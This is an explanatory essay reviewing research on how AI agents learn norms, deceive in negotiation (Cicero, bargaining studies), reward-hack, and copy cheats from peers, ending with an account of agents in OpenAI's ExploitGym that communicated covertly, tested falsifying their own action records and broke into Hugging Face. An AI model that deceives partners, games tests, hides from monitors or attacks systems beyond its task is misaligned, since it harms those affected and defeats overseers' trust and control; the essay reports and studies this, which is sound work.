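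On a scale where 1 is the highest score theoretically possible, the agents averaged 0.43. Only five were clearly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each situation with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations labelled as requiring persuasion, following conventions, negotiating, coordinating or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the rational one mainly in being better at persuasion, and the worst agents were especially bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

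These results are weak evidence about what today's models can do. Gemma 2 was a small model even when the contest took place in 2024, and Smith and colleagues attribute many failures to agents that lost track of their goals or produced irrelevant text. Several teams also reported much better scores during development, so they may have tailored their agents too closely to the practice situations. But the contest shows that having read about human norms is not enough to make an agent good at upholding them, because that also takes practical skills, such as persuading a colleague to join a strike or hitting a berry thief with a beam.

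### Playing with people

Agents that train only with each other don't encounter human habits, so a human partner is a stranger to them. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied how well agents work with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward, so their interests don't conflict and any failure to work together is a failure of coordination.

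The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves and others with a model of a human player, which they had built by imitating recordings of people playing together. The agents trained with copies did extremely well with those copies, but with human-like partners they did much worse than the agents trained with the human model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

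An agent trained with copies of itself learns to rely on a partner that is equally fast and precise and shares all its habits. If both copies always go round a counter in the same direction, neither needs to learn what to do when they meet head-on. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can then ruin the plan for both. Expecting too much of the other player does less harm in a purely competitive game, because an opponent that plays worse than expected usually makes winning easier.

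Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) had more success with people in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. Their agents learned to play capture the flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. They saw only the screen and the score and never learned from recordings of people, but they discovered tactics that human players also use, such as guarding their base, following a teammate and waiting in the enemy's base for the flag to reappear.

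In a tournament that mixed agents with 40 human players, the agents won more often than strong human players, and participants rated them as more collaborative than human teammates. The agents could not talk to their teammates or agree on a plan, so this rating reflects how well they played alongside people.

These agents worked better with people than the *Overcooked* agents did, probably for two reasons. The researchers trained 30 agents together and kept changing who played with whom and on which map, so no agent could rely on one partner's habits. Their game is also more forgiving. A skilled player who follows a teammate towards the enemy base is useful even if the teammate does something odd, whereas a cook standing in the wrong place can stop all work in a small kitchen.

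Later work on *Overcooked* suggests that training with varied partners matters even in the game's cramped kitchens. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with many separately trained partners, including unskilled versions saved from early in their training. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained with copies of themselves or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner. The method used no recordings of human games, but the unskilled partners gave the agent experience with mistakes, which people often make.

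More recent tests have paired people with language models. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas in which they could communicate with their partners. People usually cooperate less with machines than with one another, and they did here when the agents acted selfishly or were always cooperative. Only agents with a "fair" persona drew as much cooperation as human partners did. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises to cooperate, as people did, but they still established cooperation as the norm.

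Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, studied a faster kind of interaction, a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach a crossing and each player controls only its own speed. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they speed up or slow down. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they crash, both lose all their points, and the driver ends with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. A pair that quickly settles who goes first can finish with a combined total of almost 150 points, compared with −250 after a crash.

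The researchers recorded 3,456 games between people, then had five language models take over from one player at thousands of moments in those games. Three of the models made a crash more likely without crossing first more often. A fourth crossed first more often but took more risks, and the fifth was safer than people but too timid. Asking the models to think about the other player's intentions did not solve the problem, and telling them to put safety first made them too cautious.

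Yang and colleagues then compared good and bad games between people and identified three things that successful pairs did. They made it clear early who would go first. They respected whichever player had the advantage of position or speed. They also took complementary attitudes, with one player claiming the right of way and the other giving way.

The researchers measured these attitudes as angles, where 0° means caring only about one's own points and 90° means caring only about the other player's. Successful pairs had angles that added up to about 90°. Two purely selfish players (a total of 0°) would both race ahead, while two perfect altruists (a total of 180°) would both hold back. Concern for others is therefore not enough to settle who goes first, and the players also need a convention.

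Adding the three principles to the models' instructions improved all five models. The researchers then trained smaller, faster programs to imitate the improved models and had them play live against people. The total score was nearly four times that of a baseline strategy and 43% higher than that of human pairs. But the principles came from human games, and the researchers found them rather than the models.

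### What agents can work out without people

Some conventions are good solutions to problems that agents and people share, and agents can find these conventions without human data. Scarce fruit became expensive in Fruit Market, and the capture-the-flag agents learned to guard their base. According to DeepMind's summary of the taboo study, agents in a river-cleaning game took turns cleaning, as groups of human players did, although other arrangements, such as dividing up the territory, were also possible.

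Other conventions are one choice among several that would work equally well, such as which way to walk round a kitchen counter. Agents that train together usually settle on one, but nothing in the game favours the one that people use. To share a human convention of this kind, an agent needs some information about people, whether from playing with them, from recordings or from text. An agent trained with varied partners can instead learn to adapt to each one, and so work well with people without knowing their conventions in advance.

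An agent that adapts in this way treats human norms as facts about its partners, much like facts about the kitchen's layout. In *Overcooked*, it uses this knowledge to help because the reward is shared. Where interests differ, an agent can use the same knowledge to identify whom it can safely exploit, as COOPER did with the players that never retaliated.

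## How do negotiating agents come to deceive?

An agent that can predict how others will react can also gain by misleading them. Negotiation offers many chances to do this because each side knows things the other does not, such as how much it wants an item or what it plans to do next. Researchers have found artificial agents giving false impressions of both. But most of these agents had also learned from human writing, so it is hard to tell how much of the deception came from reward.

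Under a common definition, an agent deceives if its behaviour leads another to believe something false and the agent gains as a result. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) takes its formal definition from signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. Because such a definition looks only at effects, an observer can apply it without knowing what happens inside the agent, but it does not distinguish an agent that plans to mislead from one that has only learned which words tend to come before a good result. It also covers literally true statements that mislead, but not lies that nobody believes.

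### A false concession

Suppose that two players, A and B, have to divide one book, two hats and three balls. Each knows only its own values:

| | Book | Each hat | Each ball | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Value to B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

If both are open about what they want, the balls go to B and the book goes to A, who values it more. The hats are worth the same to both, so each player takes one. A gets 4 + 3 = 7 points and B gets 3 + 3 = 6.

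A could instead pretend to want the balls, demanding them at first and then giving up all three in return for the book and both hats. A would then have 10 points and B would have 3. B may accept because three balls are better than no deal, and because A seems to have made a sacrifice that deserves one in return. The pretence moves one hat from B to A and leaves the total at 13 points.

### Bargaining for points

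In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to play this kind of game in English. They first collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls. The full set of items was worth 10 points to each person, but neither could see how many points each item was worth to the other. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

The researchers trained a network to imitate these people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for the points it won in bargaining with a copy of the imitating network. When both sides learned at once, their language drifted away from English, so the researchers kept the copy fixed and, after every four updates that rewarded points, made one that trained the agent to imitate people.

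They also gave some agents a way of planning. Before each turn, the agent composed ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average result. The agents then bargained with people, who believed that they were dealing with other people:

| Training and planning | Average score, agent v. person | Score when they agreed | Dialogues that ended in a deal |
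|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 v. 5.8 | 6.2 v. 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reward | 4.3 v. 5.0 | 6.4 v. 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Imitation, with planning | 5.2 v. 5.4 | 7.1 v. 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Imitation, then reward, with planning | 4.6 v. 4.2 | 8.0 v. 7.1 | 57.2% |

The agent with both reward training and planning was the only one to outscore its human partners. But it earned slightly less overall than the agent that only imitated people, because many people walked away from it, often preferring no points to giving in to a stubborn partner. The imitating network it had practised against was much more compliant, and the two reached a deal in 94% of their dialogues.

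Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their agents showed interest in a worthless item and later "compromised" by giving it up. In one dialogue, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It offered the person a ball and asked for everything else, including four books that were worth nothing to it. When the person refused, the agent said it needed the hats but the person could have the rest. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

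The example fits the definition of deception only if the person took the agent's greedy opening demand as a sign of what it wanted. Nobody checked what the person came to believe about the books, and greedy opening demands are a normal part of haggling.

### Discovered or copied?

Facebook's announcement of the work, *Deal or no deal* (2017), says that people regularly feign interest when they negotiate, but that the bot discovered this tactic for itself. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016), a study of human bargaining, confirms that negotiators pretend to want something so they can trade it for what they really want.

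Lewis and colleagues have some evidence that their agents discovered deception rather than copied it. The people in their dialogues were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would seldom deceive. But some of those people may well have bluffed. The planning step also selected only from messages the network produced, so it could pick a deceptive message but not create one.

Imitation and reward probably both contributed. The agent learned to ask for books by imitating people, most of whom presumably wanted them. Reward then strengthened the request whenever it led to a better deal, even if the books were worthless to the agent, so its requests became less tied to what it valued. One could measure how much reward contributed by comparing how often the agent asked for items worthless to it before and after reinforcement learning.

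The agents also often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a different offer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that these words usually came near the end of the human dialogues, with little bargaining afterward, so the agents learned to expect offers containing them to succeed. An agent can mislead people this way with little intent, by predicting how a conversation will go, without any idea of what the other person believes.

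### Why talk needs some common interest

The Facebook agents started with a language that people already understood. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) studied agents that had to develop their own. Two agents divided a collection of peppers, cherries and strawberries, neither knowing how much the other valued each item. They could propose specific divisions, which took effect if the other agent accepted. They could also exchange strings of symbols that had no fixed meaning and did not bind the sender, a kind of message economists call cheap talk.

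Self-interested agents, each rewarded only for its own items, learned to bargain with proposals. They achieved 87% of the highest possible joint score when they had both proposals and messages. When they could see only each other's messages, they mostly repeated a single symbol and demanded all the items at every turn. They then achieved 75%, about the same as the 77% they achieved without any communication. Prosocial agents, each rewarded for the sum of both scores, achieved 99% with messages alone.

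Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the agents' values from their messages. It predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time for prosocial pairs and 25% of the time for selfish pairs, compared with 20% by chance. In the prosocial pairs, one agent had learned to report its values, and the other used them to work out the best division.

The game with the balls shows why selfish agents do not get this far. Suppose a symbol comes to mean "I want the balls", and B responds by giving more in exchange for them. A then gains by sending that symbol whatever its real values are. Once A always sends it, the symbol carries no information, and B does best to ignore it. A then has no reason to send one symbol rather than another. If A and B share their points, however, A benefits when B knows its true values, so the symbol keeps its meaning. The economists Crawford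 and Sobel showed in 1982 that we should expect no communication through cheap talk once two parties' interests differ enough.

Deception therefore depends on communication being mostly honest. The selfish agents did not lie to each other because they never developed a language they could lie in. Agents that learn a human language learn words that already have meanings, which people already trust to some extent, before the agents have any reason to abuse those meanings or that trust.

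### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program Meta built to play the game with people.

Cicero had a planner that chose its moves and a language model that wrote its messages. To connect them, the researchers labelled messages from about 40,000 human games with the moves they implied. The labelling program had learned only from conversations in which an automatic lie detector found no deception. The language model then learned to write messages that matched given moves. During a game, the planner supplied the moves Cicero intended to make that turn, so each message was supposed to agree with Cicero's plan when it was sent.

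Cicero's messages did not always match its plans, so a filter removed messages that seemed to contradict them. In a small test, it caught 65% of the messages it should have removed. Another filter estimated how each message would affect Cicero's chances and removed damaging ones, such as a warning to the victim of a coming attack. Cicero was therefore designed to avoid lying about its plans, but it could still conceal them.

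Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told it was a program. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues called it "largely honest and helpful".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the games and disagreed, in a survey also called *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England support there, and once England trusted it, told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Another time, Cicero explained a gap in its replies with a made-up story about a girlfriend. That lie probably came from imitating human players, and the system for keeping messages honest didn't prevent it because that system dealt only with moves.

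Mike Lewis, a member of the Cicero team, said publicly that Cicero's messages matched its current plans but that it sometimes changed those plans. Park and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the North Sea episode, because Cicero had planned the betrayal before it made the promise. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Cicero recalculated its plan after every message. Each message could technically have matched its plan at the time, if Cicero dropped the betrayal when it made the promise and then returned to it. The post argues that this is an absurd way to think about honesty, because we expect people's intentions to last more than a few seconds, and we expect people who change their plans to warn those who relied on them.

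Both accounts describe deception if it is defined by its effects. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses such a definition and classifies Cicero's behavior as unambiguously deceptive, although its designers had aimed for honesty. The dispute about intent is harder to settle from the conversations alone. But Cicero computed an explicit plan for each message, so a record of those plans would show whether it planned to support England when it promised to.

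Cicero is weaker evidence that reward teaches agents to lie. Its reinforcement learning took place in games without conversation, and its language model learned by imitation. No stage of training rewarded a message for deceiving anyone. The closest thing to such a reward was a filter that the designers deliberately added to withhold messages damaging to Cicero.

Cicero won mainly through its strategy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports two dozen further games, with more than 200 hours of human play, in which Cicero consistently beat people but was poor at deception and persuasion.

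### Haggling over groceries

The language models of 2026 can bargain without special training. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (May 2026) had five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba haggle over items such as rice and soap. Copies of the same model played buyer and seller. The buyer's highest acceptable price was above the seller's lowest, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded midway between the two prices.

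The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's limit and ran 320 negotiations per model. Another language model, which could see both limits, rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even against one's own interest. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. Most of its misleading statements were technically true, but some were lies. In one negotiation, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed its minimum price was about a dollar higher than it really was.

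The dishonesty did not help the better-informed side, which should have had the advantage in these one-sided negotiations. The uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the available gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side's claims were not credible enough to move the price. The uninformed side made ambitious offers, which contained no factual claims to doubt.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it with its share of the gain. They tested the same model before and after training, a comparison that was missing for feigned interest. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by 45% of the distance between the two limits, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A trained seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72. One training method made the seller so aggressive that the untrained buyer paid more than its limit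 on average and lost money.

When one model learned both roles by playing itself, the result favoured the seller. The two sides also closed fewer deals, and their combined gain fell by up to 14% of the total available.

There is strong evidence that reward made these agents bargain harder, but weaker evidence that it taught them to use more deceptive language. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that training mainly changed the prices the agents named, while their messages stayed bland. In the example they give, a model's messages were nearly identical before and after training. The judge saw the offers as well as the messages, so it may have counted hard bargaining as dishonesty.

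### Planning to break a promise

An agent can also mislead others about what it is going to do. In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and then chose its actual move. The researchers counted a broken promise as premeditated if the agent had planned a different move from the one it announced and then carried out that plan.

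How often GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke its word when everyone's reward depended on the member who made the least effort, but it did so 62% of the time when one member had to give up some reward for the whole group. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across games. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of them were premeditated.

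These written plans may not reflect the process that produced the models' moves. The agents also had instructions to maximise their own outcome and to plan an announcement separately from a move, and they received a reminder of the plan before they acted. This probably made an agent more likely to consider announcing one move and making another, and then to do so.

A broken promise is not always a successful deception. In one of the games, five diners split a bill, and ordering an expensive meal is equivalent to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT agents usually promised to order cheaply and then ordered the expensive meal. They hardly trusted one another, and each earned 2 points, the same as if they had all openly ordered expensive meals. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, which earned them nearly 3 points each.

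Agents gained from false promises when the listener believed them. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to order cheaply when the others said they would, and it earned 0.02 points per round while they earned 2.62. It earned 0.82 among four GPT agents, while they earned 2.37. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, because it heard more false promises before it chose.

### When deception pays

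An agent can benefit from deception when it has something to hide, gains from another's mistake, faces a listener who acts on what it says, and can bear the risk of failure. In the game with the balls, A earns 7 points by being honest and 10 by bluffing successfully. If a failed bluff means no deal and no points, bluffing earns A more on average than honesty only if it works more than 70% of the time.

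A bluff can be hard to resist because it makes an unequal deal look fair. Gratch and colleagues asked 75 people to imagine dividing a basket of fruit and showed everyone the same offer. 88% accepted when the partner falsely claimed to want the same things they did. When the partner was honest about its preferences, the acceptance rate was only 58%, because people could see that it was keeping most of the benefit. The people who heard the lie trusted their partner no less than those who heard the truth.

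B can test A's claim with a counter-offer, as Gratch and colleagues recommend. Suppose A has said that each ball is worth 2 points to it, the book 2 and each hat 1. B can reply, "Then take the balls and the book, and I'll keep the hats." If A's claim were true, this deal would give it 8 points, twice as much as the book and both hats would. In fact the deal gives it only 4. A must either refuse, which exposes the bluff, or accept and end up with 3 points fewer than it would have got by being honest. Binding proposals help in a similar way, since a player that makes a false offer may be held to it.

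When agents meet repeatedly, a bluff can lose A future deals. Suppose that A and B have a 90% chance of meeting again after each deal, and that B will never deal with A again after discovering a bluff. Honesty gives A an expected total of 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 points. If B discovers each bluff with probability q, bluffing every time gives A 10/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)). The two totals are equal when q is 1/21, so honesty is better if the chance of discovery is at least 5%. But if B never learns what the balls were worth to A, bluffing still earns A more. Deterring A also requires B to give up the 3 points it still gets from each dishonest deal, which is easier if B can find another partner.

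Cao and colleagues suspect that their selfish agents failed to develop a language partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a false message. They did not test repeated games, but they did test whether agents benefit from knowing who their partners are. They trained one agent with a mixed community of ten selfish and prosocial agents. When a selfish agent that went second could recognise its partners, its score against the only prosocial member rose from 76% to 95% of the maximum. Recognising partners can therefore help a selfish agent exploit the generous ones, as well as help agents remember who is dishonest. A reputation that others share is a better safeguard. The COOPER agents held back from exploiting generous players because everyone else would have heard about it.

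In the games that Shi and colleagues ran, every agent saw all the announcements and moves after each round, which should favour honesty. In the game with the shared bill, Claude agents broke every promise in the first round, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT agents broke at least 90% of theirs throughout. In the game where one member had to pay for the group, the share of promises GPT agents broke rose from 10% to more than 30%. The lone Llama agent was still losing to its partners after ten rounds.

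When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, playing repeated rounds made the agents honest but not more cooperative. In the first round, they nearly always promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal, and their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They kept ordering the expensive meal and earning 2 points each.

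## Do language-model agents learn to cheat, and does cheating spread among them?

A negotiating agent can gain by misleading the other side. An agent doing a job for someone can also gain by cheating that person if it can score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models learn to do this when training rewards it. Experiments in 2026 found that some models that rarely cheat alone often cheat after seeing another agent do it.

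### Why training can teach cheating

Suppose a company wants a model to write working programs. People cannot check every program by hand, so training rewards the model whenever its program passes a set of tests. Most programs that pass do work, but a program can also pass by recognising the exact test inputs and returning the expected answers, and this earns the same reward.

Training can make such cheating common even if it is very rare at first. If the problems are hard, an honest attempt might pass only 5% of the time, while a cheat always passes. If the model cheats in one attempt out of 1,000, then 100,000 attempts will include 100 successful cheats and about 5,000 honest successes. Cheats are 0.1% of all attempts but 2% of rewarded ones. If training only makes the next round of attempts resemble the rewarded ones, and honest attempts get no better, the share of cheating rises from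 0.1% to 2%, then to 29%, then to 89%.

On easier problems, where honest attempts pass 90% of the time, cheating would take 66 rounds to make up half of all attempts. On impossible problems, only cheating is rewarded. Real training changes a model more gradually than in this calculation, and honest skill usually improves too, but the calculation shows why training on very hard tasks is especially likely to produce cheating.

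Training can reinforce a cheat only after the model has tried it. The hide-and-seek agents had to discover box surfing by chance, but a language model has read a great deal about software and can work out where a test is weak. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in training that had to recreate a piece of software. The agent obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it briefly questioned whether this was allowed and then continued.

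Language models that cheat often understand what people want. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task. The models showed that they knew users would not want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked.

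### From cheating on code to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat on coding tasks changes how a model behaves more generally. They told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat also behaved worse on tests unrelated to coding. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, models still learned to cheat, but their other behaviour worsened much less.

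*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A model trained on forbidden cheats may go from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the prompt permits the cheats, the model is following instructions when it uses them, so it has less reason to draw that conclusion.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and tools. They gave four models, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, programming problems with three known ways to cheat. At first the models cheated inconsistently. They cheated more reliably after the researchers switched to harder problems, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

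When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the cheats only from about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and research papers, and they almost never used them before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then taught the two Olmo models to cheat regularly, but not the two GPT-OSS models.

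Misconduct beyond cheating varied across tests and runs. In the four runs where Olmo models learned to cheat from documents alone, they framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of trials in one test and interfered with monitoring in 4% to 15% of trials in another. They gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 8% of the time. Misconduct clearly increased in the larger Olmo model compared with one trained the same way but with the cheats disabled. The result for the smaller model was less certain because its comparison model had also become slightly worse. Reading the documents made two of the four models behave worse even before reinforcement learning, so reward was not the only cause.

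Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorised the three cheats, which would be unlikely to change their other behaviour. A reader found some support for this by deleting one model's written reasoning. The model still cheated in all 20 samples, as expected if cheating had become a fixed habit.

They also tried telling a model that cheating was acceptable. It learned to cheat under every prompt, and did so soonest when instructed to cheat. But they did not find the clear benefit that MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported, and models trained with such prompts had some of the highest rates of misconduct. They tested this in only one small model, so the results do not rule out a benefit in larger ones.

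Cheating can also spread from minor tasks to serious ones when models learn it from examples rather than from reward. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on cheats that did little harm raised the rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious consequences from 28% to 78%. After training only on tasks without oversight, models succeeded in evading oversight to cheat 50% of the time, up from 23%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so generalising between them was easier than it would be in ordinary work.

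### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that measures how often AI agents cheat, among other risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

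Even low cheating rates matter for an agent that works all day. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If an agent had 20 independent chances a day, it would cheat at least once on 57% of days at a rate of 4.1%, and on 15% of days at a rate of 0.8%.

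The UK AI Security Institute published a similar study in July 2026. It asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to break into simulated computer systems, with clear rules about which methods they could use. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so these figures do not show whether models improved between July and December.

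When the institute questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit that they had cheated, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers thought the cheating came from how developers had trained the models. Gray Swan's results also suggest that training matters, since they differed widely between models given the same 25 scenarios. Skill may account for some of the variation, because a model that can do a task honestly has less need to cheat.

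### How one agent's cheat affects others

These tests examined one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents cheat more when they can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Its instructions were not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

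Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their members' code. The system marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example was often enough:

| Model | Cheating with no cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat | With three accepted cheats |
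|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna cheated 44% of the time in teams, even though no teammate had cheated, but only 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when they read this sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents cheated when Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

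There are two likely reasons for the copying. The word "accepted" may work as permission, or the record may show the agent a method that works. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But 68% is still high, and most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

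Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code but not whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. In the first round after the planted agent first cheated, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying probably explains most of this difference, but seeing honest agents fail may also have contributed. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while no agents shown an empty record did.

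The agents' weights did not change, so the effect depended on what was in an agent's context. When a second problem came up in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

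Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the earlier cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it did. A second warning reduced cheating further. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

Honest agents also struggled in a group where the researchers had not planted a cheat. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a way of getting false proofs accepted began to spread among AI research agents. Some agents checked the work, warned the others and protested, but Vaid notes that they lacked the tools to stop the cheating. Vaid suggests letting honest agents reverse an acceptance, and withholding the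 label until code has passed hidden tests.

The most striking exception in Vaid's experiments was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of computer-security exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

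*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. The three researchers, two from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

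The trouble began with 198 of the 898 exercises, which OpenAI's models had never solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained their hidden strings by cheating, but they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. They aimed to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

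The belief was false. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the string, so many of the agents had nothing to gain from the attack. Even so, they were trying to raise their scores. Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
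|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Access or resources that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did this sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it in detail. Copies of the model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

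Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful tests of this. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer. The researchers found very little reasoning about hiding from people, though their search may have missed some.

### Peer pressure and sacrifice

More than 90% of the 533 agents that used the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that the attack was out of bounds but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems. After a different agent posted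 "GO" and a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped went ahead as if someone in charge had given permission.

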